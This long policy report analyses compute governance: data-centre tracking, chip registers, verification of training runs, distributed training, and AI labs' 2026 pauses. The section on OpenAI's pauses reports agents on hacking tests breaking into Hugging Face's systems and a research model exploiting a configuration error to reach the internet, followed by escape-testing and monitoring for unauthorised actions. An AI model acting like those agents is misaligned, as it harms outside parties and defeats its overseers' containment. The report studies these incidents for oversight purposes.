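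Analysts at Cleanview, a company that sells data on American data centres, check new satellite images every month and record when each building's foundations and steel appear. In November 2026 they counted 65 gigawatts of data centres in operation and 58 gigawatts under construction. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter, down from a record 11.7 in the second, and another 4.6 in October. These totals are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Cleanview includes data centres of all kinds but covers only the United States.

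A government that wanted to limit total compute could use such counts mainly as early warning. Cleanview notes that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago, so the government could see most large additions coming. A few sites also account for much of the growth, and inspectors could visit them without a large staff. Three projects, one for Anthropic, one for Microsoft, and one for Oracle and OpenAI, made up 35% of the capacity started in October.

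### Chip registers and location checks

A register would track the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register, combined with records of each chip's movements and checks on buyers. It remains a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a register as achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023 and officials could record new chips there. Analysts can already use customs data to follow shipments and look for signs of smuggling.

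However, millions of chips are already in use, and nobody registered them when they left the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check the locations and owners of random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, and could perhaps establish this information retroactively for many older chips. It is the most detailed study of how governments could check compliance with rules on AI, but it is a working paper, by researchers at RAND and other institutions, and had not been peer-reviewed.

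Software can also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × round-trip time

If a chip answers a server's challenge within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line. Using several servers can narrow the area further. This method could show which country a chip is in but might not distinguish between two neighbouring data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100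 already has a secure processing area that could answer the challenges.

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a location signal or a periodic audit. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should instead be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

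The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

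The journalist Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed in early December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act had not yet become law at that point, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act would help enforce export controls, but it would add little to what the government knows about the leading American laboratories. This is because the Act covers only chips abroad, and Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene are all in the United States.

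### Who is using the chips

SpaceX rents chips to rivals at both its Memphis sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the only user of the older site. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's own laboratory, Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes AI coding software. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google. Outsiders know about these arrangements from company announcements or investors' documents. Satellite images would not have shown which laboratory was using the chips.

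For other sites, Epoch AI often has to guess the owner or user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", although the owner is certain. For a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Epoch AI marks both the owner and the user, Meta, as speculative. It says that even with a perfect estimate of a site's capacity, outsiders sometimes don't know who uses the site or how much of it each user has.

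Anthropic's total compute is hard to estimate because its share of Colossus 2 is unknown. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates give 818,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, 293,000 at Lake Mariner, which has Google's chips, and 276,000 at Colossus 1. If Anthropic uses all of these, it has about 1.39 million before counting Colossus 2. Its share of Colossus 2 could in principle add anything from almost nothing to almost 1.48 million, for a total of 1.4 to 2.9 million. That range is wider than the stated error in a typical capacity estimate. Capacity that Anthropic rents at other cloud sites would add to the total.

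Cloud companies' billing records show how computing is split among customers. Under "know your customer" rules like those for banks, the companies would also have to check each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the chips. President Biden's 2023 order required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such checks as feasible in the near term and straightforward for any one provider, though harder to coordinate across several.

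The paper also describes Egan and Heim's proposal that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours. A warning could help identify an unfamiliar company preparing a large run, but it would reveal very little about OpenAI, whose fleet at the end of 2025 would pass the threshold every 2.3 days whether or not OpenAI was training anything large.

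Renting chips also complicates enforcement, because either the laboratory or the cloud provider could be responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations they detect on their own chips. A provider that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would then also come under suspicion.

### Telling training from inference

Because the chips in a large pretraining run work in step, power use stays high for weeks and network traffic follows a regular rhythm. Serving customers uses smaller groups of chips that work independently, and the load rises and falls with demand. An inspector with access to power and network readings can look for these patterns. Readings from inside the servers, such as how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used, provide more detail.

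*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. But the software only had to distinguish AI training from other computing, which is easier than separating a laboratory's research from its work serving customers. Nobody in these settings had a reason to disguise the work, either. The paper found no published false-alarm rate for methods that use power readings alone.

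An accuracy of 95% would also be too low for a tight allocation limit. Suppose a laboratory may use 5% of its compute to advance capabilities and uses exactly that much. If software misclassifies 5% of the compute in each category, the measured share is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.5%

The laboratory would appear to be using nearly twice its allowance. An inspector who knew the error rates could correct the total, but only if those rates did not change when the laboratory's models and methods did.

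A model can produce the same power and network readings whether it is writing code for a customer or for the company's own researchers, so better sensors would not fully reveal what a data centre is being used for. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation also consist largely of inference, so they can look like customer use. To classify this work, an inspector has to know who requested it and what happened to the output.

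The software that assigns jobs to a laboratory's chips can record in the laboratory's own logs who submitted each job, which code it ran, and how many chips it used for how long. An inspector can add up the chip-hours and compare the total with the chip-hours available from the whole fleet.

To check that the logs are true, the inspector can repeat some of the work. During training, the laboratory regularly saves a copy of the model. The inspector picks a random stretch between two saved copies, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result is close to the later copy. An exact match is often impossible because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and each test works perfectly, the chance of finding at least one false stretch in *n* random tests is

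1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the stretches in a declared training run are false, repeating 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a run of 10,000 stretches, that means repeating only 0.6% of the work. Baker and colleagues therefore see random sampling as promising, though researchers still need reliable ways to recognise results that look right but didn't come from the declared training.

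Repeating declared jobs also can't reveal undeclared ones. To find those, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which power meters and other sensors measure how much work the chips did, and the inspector checks whether the declared jobs account for it. The measurements are imprecise, and with fleets this large a small error could hide a lot of compute. If 10% of a month's work at Colossus 2 were unexplained, that would be about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the August capacity, nearly California's threshold.

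Evaluators working inside the laboratory could help determine what its computing power is being used for by reading planning documents, comparing them with the job logs, and asking researchers about the purpose of their experiments. What they learned would depend on the access the company gave them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme by Brundage and colleagues that grades AI audits at four levels of assurance. The highest level combines short-notice inspections, hardware checks and continuous monitoring designed to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues judged that level neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

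### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Baker and colleagues both assess how mature these methods are. Taken together, their assessments look like this:

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Location and rough capacity of large sites | In use |
| On-site inspections | Number and type of chips | Ready, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
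| Cloud billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Ready, one provider at a time |
| Workload classification | Broad type of work | Ready where operators cooperate |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | False reports, undeclared work | Ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether a declared job happened as described | Needs research and secure test clusters |
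| Power sensors for compute accounting | Whether declared jobs explain the total | Needs research and possibly millions of sensors |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Metering built into chips | Number of operations performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

The two papers appear to disagree about inspections and satellite images because they address different questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as ready, whereas Baker and colleagues treat both methods only as supplements. Nothing technical prevents inspectors from visiting a data centre today, but a visit can't prove that a determined government has no other data centres or that it reported truthfully what the chips did last month. Baker and colleagues also point out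 that a rule-breaker would choose the part of the system least likely to catch it. The chance of detection is therefore roughly that of the weakest part, and excellent satellite coverage can't make up for poor knowledge of what the chips are doing.

That standard is stricter than a national regulator needs for companies under its own jurisdiction, because the regulator can demand logs, question staff under penalty of law and fine companies for false reports. Billing records, job logs and inspections might be enough to detect large violations of a domestic rule, though no one has yet used them to enforce a limit on research compute.

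Reports from staff would be an important part of any such system, because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A company would find it hard to keep a large undeclared project secret from its employees, particularly if the law protected and rewarded those who reported it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would protect people who report illegal chip exports and give them 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Staff reporting may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what each experiment is for.

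Confidentiality is another obstacle, since checking a training run can expose the model, data and methods. One solution is a secure test cluster, where the inspector supplies and guards the chips and the laboratory controls what leaves the room. The inspector then learns little more than whether the test passed. Security features in the AI chips could serve the same purpose, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a serious attack. By their figures, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

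Regulators might not have to wait for new chips before enforcing domestic rules. The H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them suitable for near-term regulation of cooperative companies, but too easy to alter for use against an adversary. An inspector could use their readings to calculate a cluster's utilisation and determine whether a run had crossed a legal threshold. To enforce an allocation limit, the inspector would still have to match the recorded operations to job logs and ask what each job was for.

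## Experiments in distributed training: tracking fleets spread over many sites

Outsiders can find a data centre like Colossus 2 because its owner put hundreds of thousands of chips in one place. Companies do this partly because the chips in a training run have to exchange a great deal of data. Engineers are getting better at training one model on chips that are far apart. If their methods work at frontier scale, regulators will no longer be able to assume that a large run needs a large site.

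Developers can spread a training run over many sites in two ways. One company can link several very large data centres and train a single model across them. Every building is still visible from satellites, so the regulator's main problem is adding up the chips correctly. Alternatively, many people or companies can pool small clusters over the internet. None of the clusters stands out, so the regulator may not know that the run exists. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, calls linked data centres "distributed" and pooled clusters "decentralised", but many writers use either word for both.

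### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the same batch of data. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much to change every parameter. The groups average their gradients before they start the next batch, because otherwise their copies would drift apart. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so for a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, a full exchange is

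72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 GB

Links between machines inside a data centre carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, sending 144 GB would take under half a second, compared with 38 minutes over an internet connection of 500 megabits per second. A large run needs hundreds of thousands of these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

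Low-communication methods reduce the number of exchanges. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone for, say, 500 steps on its own share of the data. It then works out how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round. The sites average these changes and apply them to the shared model:

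new shared model = old shared model + step size × average change

The full method also carries some of the direction of earlier updates into each new one, which worked better than plain averaging. Each site then downloads the new shared model and starts again. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold.

Douillard and colleagues tested models of 60 to 400 million parameters, usually with eight workers, each representing one site. Their 150-million-parameter model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same data and compute (a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30, where lower is better). Ordinary training with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

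Later tests with larger models found a small penalty. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at nine model sizes. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher for the smallest model (35 million parameters) but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than under ordinary training.

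An error 1% higher sounds trivial, but error falls slowly as compute grows, so making up the difference takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI reads these results as meaning that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate,

extra compute factor ≈ (number of sites)^0.2

which gives 1.5 for eight sites and about 6 for 10,000. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near 10,000 sites.

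### One company, several large sites

Leading laboratories already train across buildings. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre and split Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Slides by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, who wrote the governance paper, list Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as further examples. If they are right about GPT-4.5, the earlier estimate of its cost may have missed some of the chips, because it relies partly on images of one site in Arizona.

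Companies link sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The run would take about 100 days and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so each exchange is 144 terabytes, a thousand times the size in the example above.

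This plan uses ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data after every batch. Each batch takes a little under five seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. The exchange just fits, because light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network and sending the data takes about another 190 at 6 petabits per second. That rate is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

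Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power, because linked sites need more permits and more complicated software, and can fail in more ways. But Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft plans to join its largest sites into one network. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion in contracts with fibre companies. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), points to further reasons for linking sites in Europe, where chips are few and scattered and member states are hard to bring to agreement on one location.

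A network of this kind would be hard to hide. Data centres become harder to spot below 100 megawatts, and the smallest site in the 10-gigawatt plan draws 300 megawatts. The dedicated fibre would also need its own permits.

### Using more of the fleet at once

An earlier section explained that OpenAI couldn't put its whole fleet on one run because the chips are in different cities, they differ in age and make, and on a million chips one fails every few minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that addresses all three problems. In ordinary DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest before a new round begins. In the new version, each site keeps training and sends in parts of its model as it goes. A central program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.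 A site that drops out rejoins later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

Google DeepMind simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the run. Ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work when it could continue without the failed chips. Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips split into eight groups, reached 88%, and the 5-billion-parameter models it produced scored about the same on benchmarks as those from ordinary training. Google DeepMind's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for training that can't drop failed chips. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run.

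The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without laying new fibre. Google estimates that training across eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits per second with this method, compared with 198 with the ordinary one.

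These are promising results at a small scale. The team had about a thousand physical chips and simulated the rest. Its largest run with published figures trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so that run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's training used more than 16,000 times as much. The experiments also did not mix chips from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, as Anthropic's fleet does.

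The experiment on borrowed chips may be the most important one for anyone trying to limit a laboratory's compute. The team gave a training run a fixed supply of chips and added spare chips from other locations for part of the time, to imitate a daily cycle of demand. When the spare chips doubled the total, runs took 75% of the normal time, whereas ordinary training was no faster. When they quadrupled it, runs took 62% of the normal time. A laboratory could use this method to train at night on chips that serve customers during the day. An inspector who counted the chips assigned to research at noon would miss the ones added at night, so an allocation limit would have to be set in chip-hours.

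Spreading training over many sites is a bigger problem for thresholds that apply to a single data centre, such as the one in the 2023 executive order, than for rules that count a model's total operations. That total can be worked out from the model's size and training data, wherever the chips were. Low-communication training gives a developer no advantage under a run cap that counts every site. For example, if training across eight sites wastes a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that could have been trained at one site with 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

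### Many small clusters

The runs that pool small clusters come mostly from start-ups that want to train open models without owning a large data centre. Prime Intellect organised one of the first big ones, INTELLECT-1, in 2024. Thirty contributors supplied up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s, across five countries. Each machine trained independently for about 38 minutes, then the machines spent one to seven minutes exchanging their changes to the model's parameters, compressed to one byte per parameter. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips were computing 83% of the time when the machines were on several continents, and 96% when all were in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a conventional one trained with similar compute around the same time.

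In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about eight times as much total compute. They let anyone with suitable hardware join, paid contributors through a blockchain, and checked each contribution by testing whether it improved the model's predictions. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants sent only the largest changes to the model, in a two-bit format, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced each participant's upload from 144 GB to about 2 GB.

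The chips computed for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say they achieved this with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second per machine. Uploading 2 GB at that speed would take well over two minutes, longer than the 70-second wait, so the limit may have applied to each chip instead. The efficiency is impressive either way, but the connections were probably better than an ordinary home's.

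Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imprecise. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 15 percentage points below K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, on a set of hard reasoning tasks. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly compared how well models from distributed training predict text, and have paid little attention to how they perform after fine-tuning.

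In both of these runs, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model among participants, so people could join with consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B. Their combined output was roughly that of 25 H100s at 30% utilisation.

| Training run | Parameters | Participants or sites | Chip time lost | Total FLOP |
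|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | up to 400 million | 8 | Not given | under 10²¹ |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 4–17% | 6 × 10²² |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 8 groups | 12%, with simulated failures | 3 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 17 on average | 5.5% | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 | Not given | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not disclosed | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5 × 10²⁶ |

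Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the same number of operations in about 16 minutes.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining, because most of the work consists of running the model on practice tasks. A participant needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that attempted the tasks used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) also describes how the company checked that strangers had done the work they claimed. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a single cluster, which suggests that it spreads out its training only when it has to.

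### How fast pooled runs are growing

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in pooled runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, and the runs published since its essay support that view. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when the essay appeared, finished within the range of the largest runs Epoch AI had listed, and Pluralis-8B used only about a twentieth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

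Epoch AI thinks internet speeds are unlikely to be the main limit, since engineers have yet to combine many of the available compression methods. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that DiLoCo's exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and work less well when a participant is slow or fails. The bigger difficulty is assembling enough chips. The largest active network that Epoch AI found had about a three-hundredth of the usable computing speed of a frontier data centre.

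Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to judge how large these networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much compute as GPT-4 took. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its miners, and nobody has yet found a way for a pooled AI model to earn its contributors as much.

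### Who would bother

Large laboratories have little reason to use pooled clusters. They can afford efficient data centres, and training across thousands of small sites could take several times as much compute for the same result. They would not gain much secrecy either, because their main sites are already known and hundreds of employees work on their models.

Groups that can't get a large site, such as start-ups, universities and volunteers, have more reason to pool clusters. So far they have worked in the open. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a blockchain. These experiments show that pooled training works, but because they were public, they are poor evidence of how easily anyone could hide a large pooled run. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that dispersal could weaken rules that rely on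 visible clusters, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, checks of financial records and registration rules based partly on memory.

A rule that slowed the frontier would also make it easier for others to catch up. The estimate of five and a half years assumes that frontier runs keep growing. If a cap held them at the size of Grok 4's, pooled runs growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's size would match them in about 2.3 years. Growth that fast is far from certain because it would require a network much larger than Folding@home ever was. Pooled clusters are unlikely to undo a slowdown among the leading laboratories within a year or two, but enforcing a much longer freeze would require a way to find them.

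## Cases in which chips or training runs were held back

A freeze lasting years is still hypothetical, but there have been a few cases of restraint. Two American laboratories postponed large training runs in 2026. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022 and tightened the restrictions in November 2026. American developers started fewer data centres in the third quarter of 2026, though it is unclear why. These are loosely natural experiments, since no researcher arranged the changes. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the estimates of time lost are rough.

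### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then deciding job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

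Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But many smaller jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure clusters, so the pause wasn't quite a cap on large runs. Whether a job had to wait depended on what it could do, such as execute code, as well as on how much compute it used.

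OpenAI did not say when it put its largest run on hold. The break-in happened in July and the run was still on hold on 18 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days and at most about eight weeks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not estimate how long its next models would be delayed. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is less than three hours of the $50 billion a year OpenAI planned to spend on compute, so most of the cost must have been in engineering and lost research time.

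OpenAI doesn't explain in either post what it did with the idle chips in the meantime. It moved safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) to the secure clusters first, so that work presumably resumed sooner. Some compute also went to new software that monitors models for unauthorised actions. OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

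This permanent slowdown may matter more than the two-week pause. If monitoring covers half of OpenAI's research compute, the same chips can do about 91% as much research computation. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it falls by just under 5%, or about two and a half weeks over a year.

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, had no part in the break-in, but early tests suggested that it might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI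 had never published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when training resumed.

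The September pause was shorter than a run cap would be, but it was broader because it included internal inference. In that respect it resembled a brief allocation limit. If all of OpenAI's capability research had stopped during the two-week pause and the 11-day one, the company would have lost 25 days of research. Much of that research continued in August, so the two pauses probably set the company back by less than 25 days, though the longer hold on the largest run may have added to the delay.

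### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the start of pretraining for a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Citing his essay, the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready.

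Small-scale research continued. Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). As a rough estimate, if better methods account for 41% of progress, as in the earlier example, six weeks of work on them would recover about two and a half weeks, leaving a delay of about three and a half weeks.

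Anthropic could recover more time by using more chips. If its fleet grows fourfold a year, as its compute spending has, the fleet will be about 17% larger after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days could then take 77 on the same share of the fleet. Together with the better methods, this would cut the delay to less than two weeks.

That is probably too optimistic, because the research also lost people. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi, but far fewer of them work on training models.

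These reports explain where the staff went but not how the chips were used. The fleet kept growing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity it was renting in December, after which Anthropic would owe about $3.1 billion a month. Leaving those chips idle for six weeks would waste more than $4 billion, so they were probably running experiments or serving customers.

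Anthropic said that 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A comparable figure for December would help to show whether Anthropic had moved chips as well as people to safety work.

Tech Trenches' sceptical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. It also points out that the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The objection about verification is sound, although Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The releases are weaker evidence and are compatible with a real delay, because a model that has yet to begin pretraining would not have reached customers in November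 anyway.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier kept its Mythos model from release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. The delay also reduced its sales, but holding back a release does not prevent internal use. A new internal rule limits such use. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. The rule is an experiment, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

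All these delays were voluntary. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. The companies chose what to stop and when, so they could avoid the most disruptive moments. A compulsory cap of the same length might therefore slow them more. But they might also look for ways around a regulator's cap, which they had little reason to do with restrictions they chose themselves.

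A longer delay would be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could let competitors get ahead. This implies that if one company slows down alone, another may advance the frontier instead. The industry as a whole could slow down very little, even if Anthropic lost the full six weeks.

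### How much compute China rents abroad

Export controls are older and much larger in scale than these pauses, and they are not voluntary. The newest is the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, has modelled what that rule might do. It estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute abroad, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 3.6 million for all of China's frontier developers. The five leading American developers had about 6.1 million almost a year earlier.

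These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, but it lowered the figure when it built a new model, whose results it describes as illustrative. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so the rented chips are concentrated in a few places.

ChinaTalk measures the effect as a delay in compute. If Chinese companies reach in June a level of compute that they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones, on the assumption that frontier training needs large clusters. In the model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute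 would therefore delay China by five to six months, and stopping all of it would delay China by somewhat more than ten.

A simpler calculation shows how much this depends on China's other sources of chips. A country that loses a third of its compute has to increase what remains by half to get back to where it was. The time this takes is

delay = log 1.5 ÷ log (yearly growth factor)

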